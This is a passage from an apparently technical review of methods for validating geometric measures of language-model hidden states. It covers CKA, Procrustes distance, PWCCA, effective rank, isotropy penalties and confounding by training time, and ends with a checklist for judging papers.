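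A 110-million-parameter transformer then learned from this text alone. A ridge probe on its hidden states explains 49% of the variance in the ideal beliefs and picks the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. Much of this performance doesn't depend on the ring, since a control model whose training text jumped between the eight directions at random reached 41% and about 52% on the same documents. Before the first switch in each document, when knowing the ring doesn't help, the two models are indistinguishable. The eight-percentage-point difference in variance explained is therefore the best estimate of what the model learned about how the variable changes.

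Jerpelea also averaged the hidden states for each of the eight directions. The averages formed a ring along the two leading axes, but this was misleading because hidden states just after a switch still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. Averages over only the tokens before the first switch did not form a ring along those axes. A plane fitted to the ring pattern still captured 38% of the variance between these averages, and the true order of the directions fitted better than all 2,519 alternative orders.

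That 38% compares with a chance level of 29%. Eight centred averages vary in at most seven dimensions and a ring pattern uses two of them, so the average over all orderings is 2/7. The ring is real but modest, and its share of the total variance of the hidden states must be much smaller. It could also come from word statistics of the kind Karkada and colleagues describe, since words typical of neighbouring directions occur near each other more often in this text.

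Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B, for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts without knowing what they might represent, and found 13 candidate groups of features. A group of features can also fill out such a shape when each feature covers its own region and their mixture carries no information, so Levinson tested whether a hidden state's position within the shape predicts next-token probabilities better than the best single feature does. Five candidates passed in at least one of two sets of samples.

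Only one of those five also did well when Levinson pushed the model towards the corners of the shape. Its corners seem to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text. It scored 0.42, while groups of randomly chosen features scored at most 0.36. Its predictive advantage held near the corners but not in the interior, where a true mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

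## How the measures are validated

Researchers can check a measure directly on artificial data, where they know the right answer. For ordinary language models, they have to validate it indirectly. They can compare it with what chance would produce, test it on changes whose effects they already know, use it to predict an outcome, or change the geometry and see how that affects the model. These checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and measures that pass the earlier ones often fail the later ones.

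### Comparison with chance

Comparing a measure with a null baseline can show that a probe recovers real information, or that hidden states overlap with the readout subspace more than with random subspaces. Because the comparison doesn't change anything in the model, it can't show that the geometry affects the model's predictions.

The baseline determines which explanations a comparison can rule out. A debiased CKA well above zero indicates more than chance agreement, as Gröger and colleagues note. But untrained networks can also score well above zero, so researchers who claim that training made two models alike need untrained networks as a baseline. If they pick the best-matching pair of layers, they need to run the same search on the baseline. If they claim that two training methods produce different geometry, they need to know how much the geometry differs between runs of the same method.

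### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging similarity scores like statistical tests. A score should change when a network's abilities change (sensitivity) and stay nearly the same when they don't (specificity). They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and several versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The best CCA version was PWCCA, which gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of the representation.

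The specificity test used BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model is further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, and Procrustes distance distinguished layers once they were four or five apart.

To test sensitivity, researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the measured difference between the original and reduced representations exceeded the usual difference between models trained from different random seeds. They also tracked how accurately a probe could classify the sentiment of film reviews as components were removed. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

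| Score | Components deleted before the score registers it | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA's weakness follows from its formula. If the covariance eigenvalues are λᵢ and only the first m components remain, the CKA between the original and the reduced version is

CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over the first m / Σ λᵢ² over all)

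*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees that a linear map can predict one representation from the other. A CKA of 0.987 is evidently not close enough. If a representation has 768 eigenvalues of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeping only the top 23 components gives a CKA of 0.987 with the original, but those components can predict only 52% of the original variance. Perfect linear prediction doesn't guarantee a high CKA either, and CKA can even be close to zero in that case.

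Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into benchmarks. From each set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. They measured how far every other representation was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed, and computed the rank correlation between the two.

| What varies | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | sentiment, by probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
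| Deleted components and pretraining seed | sentiment, by probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs whose shared words mislead | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance is the most consistent measure, but every measure does badly in the last two rows. The third row also complicates the original idea of specificity, because models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed can handle misleading sentences very differently. A measure that never changed with the seed would miss those differences.

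The probe results measure decodability and the others measure the answers of whole models, so none of them tests readout alignment. A specificity test for next-token prediction could apply the earlier stretch by diag(10, 1) and adjust the unembedding to match, which leaves the predictions unchanged. CKA and effective rank would fail this test because the stretch changes their values. Canonical correlation would pass, although scores of its kind are the most sensitive to a change of seed.

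### ReSi and later tests

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 scores and six tests on graph, image and language models. The language models are BERT, its smaller variant ALBERT, and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, all fine-tuned to classify sentences.

Two of the six tests for similarity measures use ten models that differ only in their random seed. One checks whether models with less similar representations differ more in accuracy, and the other checks whether they differ more in their individual predictions. Three more tests use groups of models trained in different ways, for example on partly random labels or on texts with a planted clue to the answer. A good measure should give higher similarity to models from the same group than to models from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

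These are some of the results for BERT on film reviews. The first and last columns are rank correlations. The middle two show how well a score separates the groups, with a maximum of 1.

| Score | Difference in predicted probabilities | Random labels | Planted clues | Distance between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
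| Procrustes, scaled to equal size | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, not scaled | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

PWCCA orders the layers perfectly, but it tends to rate two models as more similar when their predictions differ more. The two Procrustes rows differ only in preprocessing, which changes one result from 0.49 to 0.86. Across all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Its correlation with differences in accuracy is −0.06 for these BERT models. This is weaker evidence against CKA than it seems, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

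*From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses the same benchmark, ReSi, to test new scores. It notes that ReSi mostly compares final hidden layers because they feed directly into the classifier. This keeps the tests close to the models' behaviour, but the classifier chooses between two or three labels, while a language model chooses between tens of thousands of tokens. Good results on ReSi therefore don't show that a score tracks differences in next-token predictions.

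*Measuring the Measures* (2025) checks whether scores group models by family. Scores that allow less freedom in matching two models' representations separate the families better. The paper acknowledges that this test assumes different families have different representations. The families may have converged, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, in which case the test would count a score as faulty for correctly detecting the convergence.

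### Forecasting damage during fine-tuning

Forecasting is a harder test because researchers have to fix the measure before they know the outcome. The measure also has to predict the outcome better than the loss, which needs no labels and takes little compute on held-out text.

Wang tested whether spectra warn of damage during fine-tuning and found that effective rank can rise or fall as a model gets worse. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on eight repeated examples. After 1,000 steps, the held-out loss was 4.43 and the effective rank computed from eigenvalues was 329, compared with 2.53 and 175 for a healthy run. Damage is usually assumed to lower rank by collapsing representations, so a check based on that assumption would have rated the worst model the healthiest. An excessive learning rate also raised the loss, but the effective rank computed from singular values of centred data fell.

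Wang therefore built a monitor that raises an alarm when any of several spectral measures rises or falls too far. Damaged runs branched off from healthy ones after 300 steps. Wang set the thresholds on two random seeds and tested them on the third, for a total of nine tests across three kinds of damage. The monitor detected the damage within 60 steps in every test. It gave an earlier warning than the held-out loss in only one test, by a single 10-step interval, and it also raised false alarms on healthy runs.

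The direction of the change in the spectra helped identify the kind of damage, but the spectra give almost no extra warning, at least for this small model. Even a successful forecast would not show why a measure works, because how the model was trained can affect both the geometry and the outcome.

### Confounding by training time

Many published correlations come from successive checkpoints of one run, where shared drift can produce a strong correlation by itself. Here is an invented example with two runs of the same model:

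| Training step | Run A: effective rank, accuracy | Run B: effective rank, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90, 40% | 94, 42% |
| 10,000 | 70, 60% | 74, 62% |
| 100,000 | 50, 80% | 54, 82% |

At every step, the run with the higher effective rank is more accurate. Over all six checkpoints, however, the correlation between effective rank and accuracy is −0.98, only because rank falls and accuracy rises over time. This correlation is therefore not evidence that a lower rank is better.

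In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how well hidden states from 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1B predict brain activity in people reading the same sentences. This score correlated negatively, at about −0.60, with entropy, the logarithm of an effective rank computed from eigenvalues. After they controlled for the logarithm of the training step and for fixed differences between layers, the relationship became positive in all five brain regions and in the language network as a whole, and it was statistically significant in three of these six cases.

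They also measured curvature, which is how sharply the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next. After the same correction, curvature stays negatively related to the brain score in Pythia-1B, but the relationship is mostly positive in the two smallest models. The correction is also incomplete, because it assumes that the brain score changes linearly with the logarithm of the training step. Any other pattern the two measures share over time remains. Liu, Ma and colleagues call for interventions on curvature.

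Comparing different runs at the same step avoids that assumption. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) made this possible by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. If effective rank matters for accuracy, the runs with a better effective rank should also be more accurate among the ten runs of one size at step 10,000. With ten runs, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs are outliers whose loss spikes suddenly, and either could produce a strong correlation by itself, so one should repeat the calculation without them.

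The runs also provide a baseline for behaviour. On two sets of science questions, models trained with different seeds agree only moderately on individual answers from about step 10,000 onwards (0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A similar level of disagreement between models trained with different methods would therefore be little evidence that the methods affect behaviour differently.

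Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the runs develop very similarly. Probes for grammar and meaning start to improve at around step 1,000 at every model size, and most level off by step 10,000. Such phases are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one seed. This doesn't remove the confounding, though, because ten runs that drift in the same way will all show the same misleading correlation.

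Comparing seeds also can't show the effects of the training recipe, because all these runs use the same one. Testing for those effects requires other model families. Kulkarni and colleagues found that low effective rank was linked to rising loss in Pythia but not in their OLMo-style models.

### Changing the geometry

The most direct test is to change the geometry and see whether performance changes. Much of this work concerns isotropy, which is highest when a cloud of hidden states has equal variance in every direction. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks with an extra term in the loss:

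loss = task loss + λ (1 − isotropy)

A positive λ makes the hidden states more isotropic and a negative one makes them less so. They define isotropy in several steps, but these simplify to

isotropy = (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1)

where d is the width. The penalty thus raises or lowers the participation ratio, with a correction that makes the covariance more stable on small batches.

Rudman and Eickhoff found that performance tended to fall as isotropy rose, although many researchers had argued that isotropy improves representations. With a negative λ, the average score beats ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task. The gains are small, at most about 1.2 points, and may come partly from the extra settings that could be tuned in the penalised models. The difference between positive and negative values of λ is better evidence, because both kinds of run include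 the penalty. These results come from fine-tuning for tasks such as classification, so they don't show how isotropy affects next-token prediction.

They also tested an older penalty meant to increase isotropy by lowering the average cosine similarity between hidden states. It mostly shifted the average hidden state towards zero. On a sentiment task, the isotropy of the last layer was still only 0.004 to 0.007, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 4 to 6 at a width of 768. Earlier claims about the benefits of isotropy that rest on this penalty are therefore about the effects of something other than isotropy.

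Post-processing changes the vectors after training. One common method removes the highest-variance principal components from word vectors, and its inventors reported better results on word-similarity tests. Rudman and Eickhoff object that such studies rarely go beyond these tests. Editing stored vectors also doesn't change the model's own predictions, so it can show that a few high-variance directions distort cosine similarity, but not that they harm the model.

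Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, added a spectral penalty to training on three tasks, with six seeds each. At a fixed strength, the penalty slightly lowered language-modelling loss on web text. It worsened image generation and had no clear effect on audio captioning. The language result suggests that shaping a spectrum can help next-token prediction a little, but the other two results give no reason to think any spectrum is good in general.

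One objection is that a penalty changes much more than the geometry, because it alters the gradients of many weights and so perhaps what the model learns and how fast. This is partly unavoidable, since a spectrum summarises hidden states and can't change unless they do. Different changes to the hidden states can also produce the same spectrum but have different effects. In the earlier examples, a stretch that the unembedding compensates for changes the spectrum but not the predictions, while an uncompensated rotation changes the predictions but not the spectrum. The effect of changing the spectrum is therefore undefined until one specifies how to change it.

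Controls can still narrow down the explanation. Researchers can check whether the penalty also changed the mean or the lengths of the vectors, as the cosine penalty did. They can also compare it with a penalty of similar strength that doesn't change the spectrum, or produce the same spectrum with two different methods. If both methods change performance in the same way, the geometry becomes a more plausible cause. For a single trained model, researchers can directly test whether one component of the hidden state affects the prediction by replacing it and comparing the result with random changes of equal length, as Xu did.

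### Several measures on the same models

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, applied four of the measures to models that differ in their early training. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Three other versions were first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data (formal logical derivations, nested brackets, or simple algorithms such as sorting). Before switching these versions to ordinary text, they replaced the embedding and output matrices with random ones, so only the layers in between kept what they had learned.

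| First training data | Final perplexity | Accuracy on 17 language tasks | Relative loss of accuracy after pruning 40% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Algorithms | 11.088 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The perplexities correspond to losses within 0.01 of each other, but the logic model does clearly better on the tasks. Late in training, its hidden states also have the lowest eigenvalue-based effective rank and, in the middle and upper layers, the largest spectral exponent. CKA shows that its layers divide more sharply into groups, and that its middle layers are less similar to the ordinary model's than those of the other two versions are.

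Of the three measures that appear to agree, effective rank and the spectral exponent summarise the same eigenvalues, so they provide little independent confirmation of each other. CKA is more independent of them, since two models could have the same effective rank and a CKA near zero.

Stable rank, which the researchers computed on the weights, mainly separates the models with symbolic training from the one without, while effective rank singles out the logic model. At the start of training on text, the attention matrices of all three symbolic versions have a lower stable rank than those of the ordinary model. The two results are consistent, because the hidden states needn't be compact in the same models as the weights. "Low-rank" is therefore not a property of a whole model, and a paper has to say which matrix has low rank.

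In the pruning study, the researchers changed the training data rather than the geometry, so the data could have caused both the compact hidden states and the robustness to pruning. The result therefore doesn't establish that compactness makes a model easier to compress. In Kulkarni and colleagues' smallest models, a low effective rank of the unembedding coincided with more damage from quantisation. The two results involve different matrices and compression methods, so they don't conflict, but neither supports a general rule.

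Each version also has only one full run. As a check, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino trained each version with three seeds for 10 billion tokens and found that the pattern of CKA between a model's own layers barely changed between seeds, with correlations above 0.99. That check doesn't cover effective rank or pruning. It also doesn't show how similar two ordinary runs would be to each other, which is the baseline needed to judge the low CKA in the middle layers. None of the four measures involves the unembedding, so readout alignment is untested in all four models.

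### What to look for in a paper

A paper that makes a geometric claim should at least state which matrix it analyzes, what the rows are, whether the researchers subtracted the average row, and whether the summary uses singular values or eigenvalues. If it reports a spectral exponent, it should also give the range of ranks used to fit it. It should report the appropriate chance level for the claim, and the size of the effect as well as its significance.

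A comparison between models or training methods needs several seeds per condition, measured at the same step and with the same training settings. Results from one model family can support a claim about that family, but not about language models in general. If researchers propose a measure as a predictor of performance, they should show how much it improves on predictions from the loss alone, using runs that played no part in choosing the measure.

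The remaining requirement depends on what "organised for prediction" means in the paper. A probe tested on new texts, with an untrained network for comparison, can support a claim about decodability. A claim about readout alignment needs a measure that includes the unembedding. A claim that the model uses the geometry needs an intervention that changes the prediction more than random changes of the same size do, and a check on what else the intervention changed.
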